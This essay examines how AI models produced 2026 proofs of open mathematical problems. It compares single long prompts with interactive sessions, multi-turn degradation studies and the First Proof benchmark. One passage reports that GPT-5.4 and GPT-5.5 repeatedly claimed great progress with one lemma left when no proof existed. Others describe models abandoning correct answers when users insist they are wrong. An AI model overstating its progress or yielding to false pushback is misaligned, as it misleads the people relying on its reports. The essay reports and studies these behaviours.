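In July 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture together with the prompt that led to it. The conjecture is about graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). A cycle is a closed loop of edges, and a cycle double cover is a collection of cycles that together use every edge exactly twice. For example, the corners and edges of a cube form a graph, and the outlines of the six faces are a cycle double cover because every edge borders two faces. A bridge is an edge whose removal would split the network in two. It can't belong to any cycle, so a graph with a bridge has no cycle double cover. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a cycle double cover.

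*Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 1987 letter from the mathematician Bill Tutte as evidence that the problem is at least 80 years old. Most reports called it 50 years old.

The proof came from GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a version of the model that coordinates other copies of itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that finding the proof took just under an hour and used 64 agents. Yet the argument in OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* fills only about two pages.

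A standard reduction limits the problem to graphs where exactly three edges meet at each vertex. A theorem from the 1970s then gives each edge a label, a string of three bits other than 000, so that the labels at every vertex add up to 000 (bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0). The new proof replaces each label with a pair of strings whose sum is that label. Suppose that, at every vertex, each string appears in either none or two of the three pairs. Then the edges whose pairs contain 101, for example, form separate cycles, because every vertex they touch has exactly two of them. Each edge has two strings in its pair, so it lies in exactly two cycles, as the proof requires.

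At a single vertex this is easy. If the labels there are x, y and z, the pairs

{t, t + x}, {t + x, t + z}, {t, t + z}

work for any string t. But an edge has two ends, and both must give it the same pair. This condition is a system of linear equations, and the proof shows that it always has a solution. Any obstruction would have to make a certain sum odd, but the sum counts each edge either twice or not at all.

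Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester said that mathematicians could have found this proof in the 1980s. In comments that The Decoder quotes, he suggests that someone might have tried the natural labelling, seen it fail and given up, whereas the model "keeps trying small variations". This is an informed guess, since neither the proof nor the prompt includes the agents' working. If it is right, the model succeeded mainly by persisting, and the prompt may have helped it do so.

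### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* begins with the statement to prove and exact definitions, which cover awkward cases such as two edges joining the same pair of vertices. OpenAI then told the model to assume that "a complete affirmative proof exists". The conjecture was open, so this was a guess, though it resembles a hint that the conjecture can be proved. The same instruction in a prompt about the sum-product conjecture, which is false, would have led the model to look for a proof that doesn't exist.

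The next part rules out partial results, such as proofs for special kinds of graph, computer checks up to some size, or reductions to another unproved conjecture.

Most of the rest of the prompt is about organising the search. The model could use up to 64 agents at once, with no fixed number per strategy. It had to keep most agents unaware of the favoured approach so that they wouldn't all pursue the same attractive dead end. It also had to keep a register of approaches grouped by mathematical idea. An approach that stalled at a lemma as hard as the conjecture counted as blocked until there was a new idea for it. OpenAI also listed kinds of approach to explore, including "flow formulations", and the labelling at the start of the proof is a flow. That is a hint, but probably a small one, because flows were already a standard tool for this problem.

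Other agents had to look for flaws in every candidate proof. OpenAI gave them specific errors to check for, such as treating a closed path that repeats an edge as a cycle, or assuming a statement equivalent to the conjecture.

The instructions about stopping contradict each other. OpenAI asked for a complete proof or, failing that, the strongest partial result and its exact gap. A few lines later, it forbade returning a partial result. It also told the model to spend at least eight hours before thinking of "returning or giving up".

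| Part of the prompt | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Up to 64 agents, with new rounds after failures | Adds computation, if the software provides the agents |
| Agents that attack each candidate proof | Adds computation and filters out false proofs |
| Partial results don't count; return only with a complete proof | Sets a stopping rule |
| At least eight hours | Sets a minimum time |
| Assume a proof exists; don't answer that the problem is open | Removes an excuse for stopping |
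| Phrases such as "aggressively" and "before even thinking of" | Encourages |

In *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that most of the prompt is there to make the model put in the effort. Howlett thinks the eight-hour instruction may be the most important part. That seems doubtful, because the model returned after less than one hour. The instruction may have stopped it from giving up after twenty minutes, but one successful run can't show that.

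A stopping rule could make a model much more likely to find a proof even if it doesn't improve the model's reasoning. If each round of searching has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a proof, continuing for up to ten rounds, instead of reporting partial progress after the first, raises the chance of success to about 65 percent. A person could get the same improvement by typing "keep going" after each failed round, so a rule written in advance can replace that part of an interactive session without revealing anything about the proof.

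But forbidding partial results can also lead to false proofs. A model that can't find a proof must either continue until its budget runs out or return something false. A longer search also produces more false candidates, so it needs better checking. If the search generates 50 flawed proofs and the checking agents have a 2 percent chance of passing each one, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one gets through.

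### Kerger's four minutes and 148 minutes

Phillip Kerger, who works on optimisation at UC Berkeley, adapted OpenAI's prompt for a problem of his own that same month. The problem was to determine how many points a method must check to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of d variables, if it learns only the function's exact value at each point it chooses. A method from 1996 needs on the order of d² values, apart from logarithmic factors. The best known lower bound was of order d, so a method that needed far fewer values might have existed. Kerger (2026) proves in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* that no deterministic method can do better than order d²/log d. He credits the solution to the model rather than himself, writing that "the AI model used solved the problem".

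The proof uses functions that are the maximum of d/2 linear pieces. Each piece has d/2 unknown numbers, so there are d²/4 in total. A hypothetical opponent makes up the answers during the search, keeping them consistent with at least one such function. The opponent can ensure that each query either settles about one unknown in one piece or rules out only a small share of the possibilities for the others. If the search stops too early, two functions with lowest points far apart still fit every answer, so no single guess is good enough for both.

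Kerger had worked on this problem on and off for about a year. In an online discussion of the result, he said that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 kept reporting great progress with only one lemma left to prove. He tried to prove the lemma with GPT-5.5 but made no progress. In one chat he told GPT-5.5 Pro to use maxima of linear pieces, the kind of function that later worked. It reasoned for four minutes before its first reply, and most of his later messages only told it to keep going. He thinks these prompts lacked a description of what would count as a solution and an instruction to return only with a definite answer.

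The prompt that worked is about ten pages long, and GPT-5.6 Sol helped him write it. It lists more than twenty kinds of result that don't count, ten families of approach, and separate checks for upper and lower bounds. The model was to return only when it had matching bounds that had passed an audit. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro produced a proof after 148 minutes.

That first proof applies only when the search must locate the minimum value very precisely, to within about 1/d³. Kerger then gave the model a similar prompt that included the first proof, and after another 230 minutes it extended the result to the much looser accuracy of about 1/√d. So the published theorem took two requests, and the second contained a large hint. Kerger has verified the first version in Lean.

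Both the model and the prompt changed between the failure and the success:

| | Short prompts, then "keep going" | Long prompt with a stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | No proof | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | Not reported | Proof after 148 minutes |

The hint about linear pieces can't explain the difference by itself, because GPT-5.5 Pro had it too. But the long prompt also contained other mathematical suggestions, including the idea of an opponent who adapts the answers, and a warning that an exact real number can carry unlimited information, which defeats some obvious arguments. Kerger credits both the new model and the new prompt. Running the two missing combinations of model and prompt, with web search off, would show how much each contributed.

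His prompt also copied OpenAI's request for up to 64 agents, but only the software can provide them. He used the Pro version of the model in ChatGPT rather than Ultra, and Kerger doesn't report how many agents ran, if any.

### When an improvement is enough

In the step-size experiment that Bubeck and colleagues describe, GPT-5 Pro reached 1.5/L with an earlier paper to build on. Internal models with a few hours to think reached the optimal 1.75/L without that paper.

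The theorem concerns gradient descent, which repeatedly moves downhill by a step of size η times the slope. It gives a condition under which each step lowers the function by no more than the step before. GPT-5 Pro thought for 17 minutes and 35 seconds and showed that the difference between one drop and the next is at least

(3/(2L) − η) × (change in slope)².

This can't be negative when η is at most 1.5/L. The human proof of the 1.75/L bound combines several inequalities, with weights chosen so that the right terms cancel. GPT-5 Pro's argument was closer to a standard version of the proof it had been reading.

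We can't conclude that GPT-5 Pro needed more time, because the internal models were different models and Bubeck and colleagues don't say how many attempts they made. Bubeck also asked GPT-5 Pro only to improve the condition, not to find the best possible value, and 1.5/L was an improvement. That answer would not have satisfied a prompt like Kerger's, which required matching upper and lower limits. Nobody reports trying such a prompt on GPT-5 Pro, so we don't know whether it stopped at 1.5/L because it couldn't improve the result further or because it had done what Bubeck asked.

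### Wording, settings and training

People can also control how hard a model works without changing the prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* lists six levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max". A separate "pro" mode does more work before giving a single answer, and another feature lets the model coordinate several agents. According to the guide, developers should use the same prompt in pro and standard modes, because they don't need to ask the model to "think harder".

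Longer instructions can even make results worse. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent and cut total tokens by 41 to 66 percent. OpenAI cautions that results will vary, and a coding task with repeated instructions is very different from an open conjecture. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that Kerger's ten pages helped because of their length.

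Settings alone can have large effects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on puzzle games. The two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense its context when it grew too long. Someone who changed the prompt at the same time could easily have credited the new wording for the higher scores.

Training also affects whether extra time is useful. According to James R. Lee, who wrote the single prompt for Nesterov's method, OpenAI tested a model on a set of research problems called First Proof while still training it. The training was partly meant to get the model to think continuously for many hours. The model solved two of the problems at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training went on. Telling a model to keep going may do little if its training hasn't prepared it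 to use the time, which might be part of why Kerger's messages to GPT-5.5 Pro achieved so little.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that isolates how the persistence instructions in a prompt like OpenAI's affect proof search. One could run OpenAI's prompt with and without those instructions, using the same model, settings and maximum budget, and record how many tokens each run used before stopping. If the instructions only make runs longer, any advantage they give should disappear when the runs without them are automatically continued to the same length. Any advantage that remained would mean that the wording also improved how the model searched.

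### Is one prompt cheaper than a session?

The cycle double cover run lasted less than a tenth as long as the twelve-hour session on Nesterov's method. But if all 64 agents worked throughout, they put in nearly 64 agent-hours, more than five times the length of that session, which also included time Jang and Ryu spent reading and thinking. The single prompt saved a great deal of human time but may well have used much more computation.

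Tokens are a better measure than hours because they don't depend on how many agents run at once or how busy the servers are. Assuming each of the 64 agents produced 50 tokens a second, together they would have generated about 11 million in an hour, more than 80 times the average for Huang's sum-product runs. OpenAI includes the tokens from pro mode's extra work in the usage it reports, so developers who pay by the token can count them. Comparisons between models need more care, since GPT-5.6 can often do the same work as its predecessors with fewer tokens.

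The count should also include the work of preparing the prompt. Kerger's 148 minutes leave out the time GPT-5.6 Sol spent helping to write the ten pages and the year of failed attempts from which he learned what to exclude. This work matters to someone deciding how to tackle the next problem, although much of the prompt could be reused.

All this can be compared by price, but the prices are not always calculated the same way. Kerger estimates that the project used about $20 of a $200 monthly subscription, which may be far less than the computation cost OpenAI. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI put the cost of each of ten new proofs at under $2,000, using GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices. OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If nine attempts failed for every one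 that succeeded, and each attempt cost $2,000, a proof would cost $20,000 with the failures included.

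## Does a long conversation make a model reason worse?

A single prompt also leaves out the mistakes made in a long session. With those mistakes still in its context, the model might reason worse than it would about the same problem in a new chat.

A long conversation could make a model reason worse in several ways. The model may guess at something early on and then treat the guess as settled. It may repeat parts of failed attempts in later answers. A mistaken user may talk it out of a correct step. In a very long context, the model may overlook details it would have used in a short one.

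### One question in five messages

The best-known evidence comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which split ordinary test questions into pieces and spread them over several messages. In one question, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for his snowball fight. The next four mention, in order, his sister, the 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. A model that answers after the fourth message will probably say three hours, and must then revise that answer after the fifth.

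Another language model played the user. It had the whole question and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. The model under test wasn't told that more pieces would come. It could answer at any turn and its best answer counted, so it had several chances in a conversation, compared with one for a single prompt.

The final version of the study, which Laban and colleagues presented in 2026, covers 15 models and six kinds of task: writing short programs, database queries and calls to software tools, solving school maths problems, describing tables, and summarising documents. Each model attempted about 100 questions of each kind, ten times in each format. These are the averages for the maths problems:

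| How the question reached the model | Average score, 15 models |
|---|---|
| Original question in one prompt | 87% |
| The pieces joined in one prompt | 86% |
| The pieces over several turns | 60% |

Across all six tasks, the models kept an average of 95 percent of their original score with the joined prompt and 61 percent in conversation.

Most of the drop must come from giving the model the information over a conversation instead of all at once. Splitting a question also means rewording it, which could lose information or make the question harder to follow. But the joined prompt contains the same reworded pieces as the conversation, and the models did almost as well with it as with the original question. The cases from research mathematics have no such control. For example, Lee's prompt for Nesterov's method differed from the long session both in the information it contained and in how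 that information was presented.

Laban and colleagues divide the fall into two parts. For each question, a model's "aptitude" is the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its "unreliability" is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, aptitude fell by an average of 16 percent and unreliability rose by 112 percent. The models could still do almost as well as before, but they did so far less often.

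These measures are easy to misread when answers can only be right or wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem ten times out of ten from one prompt and six times out of ten in conversation. Its aptitude is 100 in both formats, even though its success rate is 40 points lower in conversation. A mathematician who needs only one proof can easily make up for this kind of loss by starting again. Laban and colleagues recommend doing this with all the requirements in a single message.

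### What goes wrong along the way

In the programming and maths tasks, models scored an average of 31 when they first answered in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when they first answered in the last fifth. Nobody controlled when the models answered, so the early answers may have come on different kinds of question. But answers also grew longer as the conversations went on, and even the correct programs were 27 percent longer than those from a single prompt. This suggests that the models were building on old guesses instead of discarding them.

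A further test gives stronger evidence that the earlier conversation itself lowers scores. After the last piece, the simulated user told the model that its answers had been wrong and listed all the pieces again. The model then had the whole question in one message and an extra attempt. Scores improved but stayed below those for the joined prompt, where there was no earlier conversation.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested how much of the harm comes from the model's own replies. The researchers took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages alone, and had the model write its final answer again. In tasks with right and wrong answers, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, raising the success rate from 69 to 75 percent. Replacement text as long as the original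 replies gave almost the same benefit, so the content of the replies seems to matter more than their length.

Some of these answers would have changed anyway, because the model was writing them a second time. But in a control with one small model, blanking the replies did much better than only regenerating the answer. Blanking helped with tool calls but hurt in programming, probably because a draft program is often worth keeping. Li and colleagues also blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64 percent of these conversations, there was at least one reply whose removal improved the result, but most single removals made no difference. In all these tests, they limited each output to 1,000 tokens, far fewer than a model needs for a hard proof.

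Ideas that the user rejects can also cause errors. In an example from *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user is buying four bags, suggests changing to two, and then decides to keep four. The correct answer is the same as if the user had never mentioned two. Yet across eight models, exchanges of this kind lowered the average score in split conversations from 55 to 47 percent. Putting two harmless clarifications in the same place instead lowered it to 51 percent. About 60 percent of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected idea.

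This damage can occur without a conversation. When Chen and colleagues put the suggestion and its rejection into a single prompt, the average score fell from 92 to 84 percent. Someone writing a prompt after a long session might therefore do better to leave out the failed approaches than to list them as failures. For a proof, however, a warning about a tempting dead end could help more than it distracts, and these tests contain nothing similar.

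The conversations in the original experiment had fewer than 20,000 tokens of context, so extreme length can't explain the losses. The models still made less use of material from the middle of the conversation. In the summarising task, where each turn added new documents, summaries written after the eighth turn took 20 percent of their citations from the newest documents, 13 percent from those of the first turn and 8 percent each from those of the second and third. At much greater lengths, models differ considerably. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, rated only Claude Opus 4.6 as highly reliable with a million tokens, but newer models have since replaced all those it covered.

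### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), He, Ramachandran and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions and then replied "You are wrong" nine times in a row, whether or not the answer was correct. On maths questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 41 percent to a low of 29, and GPT-4.1-nano's from 32 to 19. When they instead repeated the question nine times, Gemini's accuracy changed by less than 3 percentage points. So most of Gemini's drop came from being told it was wrong, rather than from the number of turns.

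On a much harder exam, where GPT-4.1-nano initially got about 10 percent of the answers right, the same kind of pressure raised its accuracy by about 2 points. Most of its first answers were wrong, so changing them was more likely to help, even if the model was only guessing again.

All these models are old, and an expert's objections are more useful than a repeated phrase. Ryu rejected most of the model's arguments in the Nesterov session, but those arguments were wrong. The danger is greater for a user who can't tell which arguments are correct, or who is attached to an approach that doesn't work.

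### Has the effect shrunk?

Laban's team has repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that accuracy fell by an average of 33 percent, compared with 39 percent before. The biggest improvement was in Python programming, where some models lost only 10 to 20 percent.

Chen and colleagues adapted their tasks from the same collection, which allows a rough comparison between a strong model from 2025 and one from 2026. Each cell gives the score from one prompt, then the score in conversation.

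| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Laban and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Luna (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Short programs | 97%, then 68% | 96%, then 93% |
| School maths | 90%, then 64% | 95%, then 77% |
| Database queries | 97%, then 44% | 94%, then 43% |
| Tool calls | 98%, then 36% | 87%, then 41% |

The loss has almost disappeared for short programs and shrunk for maths, but it has not shrunk for database queries. The table may understate the progress, because Chen and colleagues mark only the final reply, whereas Laban and colleagues count the best one. The two models also come from different companies, and some newer models do worse than Luna. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, fell from 95 to 65 percent on the maths problems.

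In another test with school maths, the loss was much smaller. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found that GPT 5.5 solved 99 percent of the problems from one prompt and 96 percent when two facts arrived late. Its score fell to 80.5 percent only when the user also changed some facts and switched from one task to another. A conversation is harder to follow when the user keeps changing the goal than when the user only adds information.

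Tack and colleagues also tested agents on 50 real software problems. GPT 5.5 solved 86 percent from a single request and 80 percent after six such additions and changes, or three fewer problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved one fewer. But the older GPT 5.1 went from 72 percent to zero because it kept using up its allowance of tool calls. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) reports that in 40 to 73 percent of tasks, models handling new requests over eight turns broke something that had worked earlier.

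More reasoning may now help too. In the original experiment, the two reasoning models lost about as much as the other models. But *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports that switching on reasoning raised scores on a newer conversation test by 7 to 14 points in all five model families that have the option.

Training can remove much of the remaining loss. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models trained on maths problems split across several turns closed 75 to 100 percent of the performance gap between the joined prompt and the conversation. Performance in a long conversation therefore depends partly on a model's training, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

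### From school problems to research proofs

In all these experiments, the simulated user knows the complete question and holds part of it back. In a research session, the user usually gives the complete question at the start, and neither the user nor the model has the proof yet. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation doesn't cover a user who wants the solution to an unsolved problem.

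A model that has the full statement of a theorem doesn't need to guess at missing facts, so the problem in the snowball example mostly disappears. But the model may still stick with a bad approach or reuse rejected arguments in later ones. Late in the session on Claude's Cycles, Claude could no longer write or run its own test programs properly. This is consistent with a long context having degraded its performance, but a software fault could have had the same result.

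Seven of Huang's eight sum-product runs ended in a correct proof even though the model's plan and draft stayed in its context, which is evidence against the idea that a long conversation makes a model reason worse.

Conversation may hurt a model's reasoning more on harder questions. Tack and colleagues gave GPT 5.5 the same database questions with and without a hint containing specialist knowledge. Removing the hint lowered the score by 3.6 percent in a single prompt and by 9 percent in conversation. But answering a database question without the hint is still far easier than proving an open theorem, and the user in this test gave no feedback on the model's answers.

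Running the joined control on a real research session would be difficult. An experimenter could paste all of Ryu's messages into one prompt, but many would make no sense without the arguments he was replying to. Adding only the good arguments would give the model hints, and adding all of them would bring back most of the long context. The method of Li and colleagues would work better. Someone could keep the mathematicians' messages, shorten or blank the failed arguments, and see whether the model finishes the proof more often. Nobody appears to have tried this on a research session.

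### Systems that gain from more turns

Many of the most successful systems for proving theorems depend on repeated turns. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a simple system to find out which parts matter. A model writes a proof in Lean. If Lean returns error messages, the model tries again with those messages and its last attempt in the context. When Lean accepts a proof, another model checks that it proves the intended theorem and doesn't exploit a loophole.

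They tested the agent with Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. For comparison, the same model attempted each problem up to 50 times independently, without feedback. The extra attempts barely helped with the hardest problems. Of the features they added, feeding errors back to the model improved results the most.

Part of the agent's gain, however, probably came from fixing code for arguments that were already sound. The most common errors were theorems or commands from Lean's library that the model had misremembered or misused, and Lean pinpoints such errors. The agent's results therefore don't show that feedback gives a model better mathematical ideas.

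Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its model Gemini Deep Think, works mainly in ordinary mathematical language. It repeatedly writes an argument, checks it and corrects it, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits Aletheia with autonomous work on four Erdős problems and with solving six of the ten First Proof problems. These successes alone don't show how much the repeated checking and correction contributed. Measuring that would require comparing Aletheia with Deep Think working in a single pass.

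In a clearer comparison from the same paper, a similar cycle of checking and refining solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The same models did much worse without the cycle, but the cycle also used more computation, which may account for some of the difference.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, guided by an expert, failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a result in algebraic geometry that mathematicians had already proved. Pharos, a system that organises many agents running on the same model, found one on its own in 20 hours. This is a single case, and the expert may have spent much less than 20 hours. Still, a 20-hour search by many agents takes a great many steps, so the case is a reason not to blame failed sessions simply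 on their number of steps.

### What makes another turn worthwhile

He and colleagues describe their results with a simple model that also helps to reconcile the two kinds of evidence. Suppose that each further turn spoils a correct answer with probability h and repairs a wrong one with probability r. If a share a of the answers is correct now, the share after one more turn is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r.

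Over many turns, this share approaches r/(r + h), wherever it started. Extra turns therefore lower accuracy if it starts above that level and raise it if it starts below.

A reliable checker changes this, because no one needs to revise a correct answer once the checker has accepted it. This effectively reduces h to zero, so accuracy can only rise. The table shows how accuracy changes over 20 turns if r and h are both 5 percent.

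| Correct at the start | After 20 turns without a checker | After 20 turns with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 96% |
| 5% | 45% | 66% |

Asking a model to reconsider is riskier on easy questions, where its first answer is usually right, than on hard theorems, where it has few correct answers to lose. A checker can also keep a correct proof from being discarded in later revisions. In practice, the chance of fixing a flawed proof will vary from turn to turn, and some proofs may be beyond repair however many turns the model gets.

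Lean is the most reliable checker in these examples. Experts and other models can also check proofs, but they make mistakes, so h is slightly above zero when they do the checking.

The checker's verdict is only part of the model's input on the next turn. Requena and colleagues compared two ways for an agent to keep track of earlier failures. In one, the agent kept its last five attempts in full, and in the other, it kept short notes on what it had learned and updated them after each attempt. The notes led to 7 percent more proofs at 20 percent lower cost, and results varied half as much between runs.

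Reminding the model of the user's request can also help. In one test by Tack and colleagues, where the user switched tasks, restating at each turn everything the user currently wanted raised GPT 5.5's score from 65 to 75 percent. The model scored 80 percent with a single prompt, so a summary at the end of a cluttered conversation recovered 10 of the 15 points lost. Putting the summary into a new chat, as Ryu did with the results he trusted, would also remove the clutter.

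Several newer research agents do this automatically. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes two of them, Danus and RMA. In Danus, many workers share a store of established facts. RMA prepares a context for each new task from its record of proof revisions and unresolved issues. But a summary can preserve a mistake. In Danus, a language model rather than a proof checker screens facts for the store, so if a false lemma is accepted, later workers may build on it without seeing the argument that produced it.

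## How can a session and a single prompt be compared fairly?

A fair comparison would change only how people ask the model, but at least six other things often change as well. The model may be a newer version, even if its name is the same. Its training data may include a proof that became public after the session, or the model may find that proof through a web search, as GPT-5.2 Pro did with the Nesterov problem. One side may use far more computation. People may try several prompts and report only the one that worked. Whoever judges whether the result is a proof may also know which kind of run produced it. Jang and Ryu, for example, judged the single-prompt proof of their own theorem.

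Most of these differences favour the single prompt because it comes second. By then the model may have improved and the proof may be online. So when a prompt does better than a session, it makes sense to check the dates of the model, the proof and the prompt before crediting its wording.

### Ten unpublished problems and an open contest

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians tried to rule out contamination by using problems with unpublished solutions. Their project, First Proof, began with ten problems from their own research, each of which they had solved in at most five pages. They put the problems online, gave everyone a week to solve them, and then released the solutions. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, call this first round an informal experiment, in which they neither enforced rules nor graded the entries.

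This made it hard to tell what the models had done themselves. Scientific American reported that several entries seemed to come from weeklong dialogues, although people were not supposed to give mathematical help. "How do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" asked Lauren Williams, one of the organisers. The number of solved problems was also uncertain. Moskowitz's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* puts it at six or more, while Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* gives as many as eight, counting partial solutions.

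Because OpenAI's entry was still in training, different versions of the model worked on different problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. After experts commented on some proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify them. They also passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI judged five of the proofs likely to be correct. It had at first believed a sixth, for problem 2, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

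We can't infer from those five proofs how often the model would succeed from one prompt, because the process mixed interactive sessions with repeated runs. OpenAI later added an appendix of prompt patterns meant to simulate what its staff had done by hand. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes this as a move from a "chaotic sprint" to a simple prompting strategy. Turning a session into a script is a good idea, but a fair test of the script would require new problems, because the solutions to these ten were already public and OpenAI's staff had seen which interventions helped.

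### The organisers take over the testing

For the second round, in June 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues ran every test themselves. Each system had to use publicly available models. It received ten new problems and had 24 hours to return its proofs without further input. It could use any number of tokens but had to log them all, including its reasoning. A single prompt to a public model counted as a system, so OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro competed under the same rules as three scaffolds from academic teams.

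Before the test, the organisers asked the problems' authors not to discuss the problems with any AI system unless the provider kept no data from the exchange. Under that condition, the authors tried GPT-5.5 at high effort settings and two rival models, with a 30-minute limit. None of these models solved any of the ten problems. Two other candidate problems were dropped because their answers followed quickly from published work. Each author also wrote down in advance what was new in the human proof and how hard it had been to find. This makes it harder to decide afterwards that a problem must have been easy because a model solved it.

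Thirty specialists then met for two days to grade 39 solutions, without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it without anyone needing to check the repair. A rule like this would have helped in grading the log of the single-prompt Nesterov proof, which had the right central idea but two unjustified steps.

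A third round followed in October with similar rules, except that wrong answers now lost points.

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Entrants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Time allowed | One week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Human help | Not checked | None | None |
| Grading | Online discussion | Blind, by referees | Blind, by referees |
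| OpenAI's public model, one prompt per problem | Not tested | 4 or 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $36 |
| ProofCouncil, a scaffold | Not tested | 6 or 7 of 10, for about $3,200 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |

The ranges for the second round come from Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, which explains that some solutions were on the edge of passing. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), the team behind the best system counts six passes. The system returned nothing for one problem because OpenAI's service kept timing out. The score is 6 of 10 if that counts as a failure and 6 of 9 if it doesn't. Either rule is reasonable, but people should choose one before they see the results.

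Seven problems had a passing solution from at least one of the four systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading this as a 70 percent score, because no single system is known to have solved all seven. A person can easily make a similar mistake with sessions by taking the best parts of many chats and comparing the result with one run of one prompt.

First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's model and ProofCouncil each solved two more problems in the third round than in the second. But the problems, the scoring and the models had all changed. Chance could also produce a gain this large. If OpenAI's entry had a 60 percent chance of solving each problem in both rounds, it would solve at least two more problems in the third round about a quarter of the time.

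The third round is more useful for comparing systems on the same ten problems. OpenAI entered GPT-6 Astra. ProofCouncil, which relied heavily on Astra but also used models from Anthropic and Google, solved two more problems at 52 times the cost. This gives a rough idea of what more computation and checking can add without a person. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) links to the prompt for Astra, the logs and the referee reports, so others can repeat the test.

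First Proof does not yet allow a fair comparison between a session and a single prompt, because nobody held interactive sessions on the same problems under the same rules. After the second round, the organisers planned an informal experiment and asked for complete transcripts showing any human involvement, but the experiment would use a separate set of problems.

### Keeping the answer out

A model can benefit from published work even if nobody has published the solution. Richard Schwartz contributed Problem 2 in the second round. He had recently proved that a paper Möbius band, a strip joined end to end with a half twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. Schwartz changed the setting so that a model couldn't simply quote this theorem. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new version fairly quickly, but someone who didn't might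 need years.

Three systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's published proof. Several solutions reused his labels and phrasing without citing him. These solutions show that the systems can adapt a long argument to a new setting, which is a real skill, but not that they could have found the argument. Adamczewski and Bloom describe Tao's view that contamination is a matter of degree. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data, and at the other, it combines known techniques, as mathematicians do all the time.

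Web search can mislead people even more directly. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of problems, didn't know about.

The safest control is to turn search off and use a model version older than any public proof, as Huang did for the sum-product conjecture. If a test needs search, experimenters can block particular sites and check which pages the model opened. When *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested whether models could grade First Proof's solutions, it blocked GitHub and the First Proof website, because the referees' reports were public, and audited the list of sites the agents visited. An audit like this can't reveal what a model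 learned in training.

People can also leak the answer by accident when they rerun a test. First Proof's report prints each author's statement below the problem. One second-round problem is whether a certain kind of structure exists, and the statement below it includes the sentence "As it turns out, there is such a structure." Other statements outline the whole proof. Anyone who pastes the full page into a prompt therefore gives the model a strong hint.

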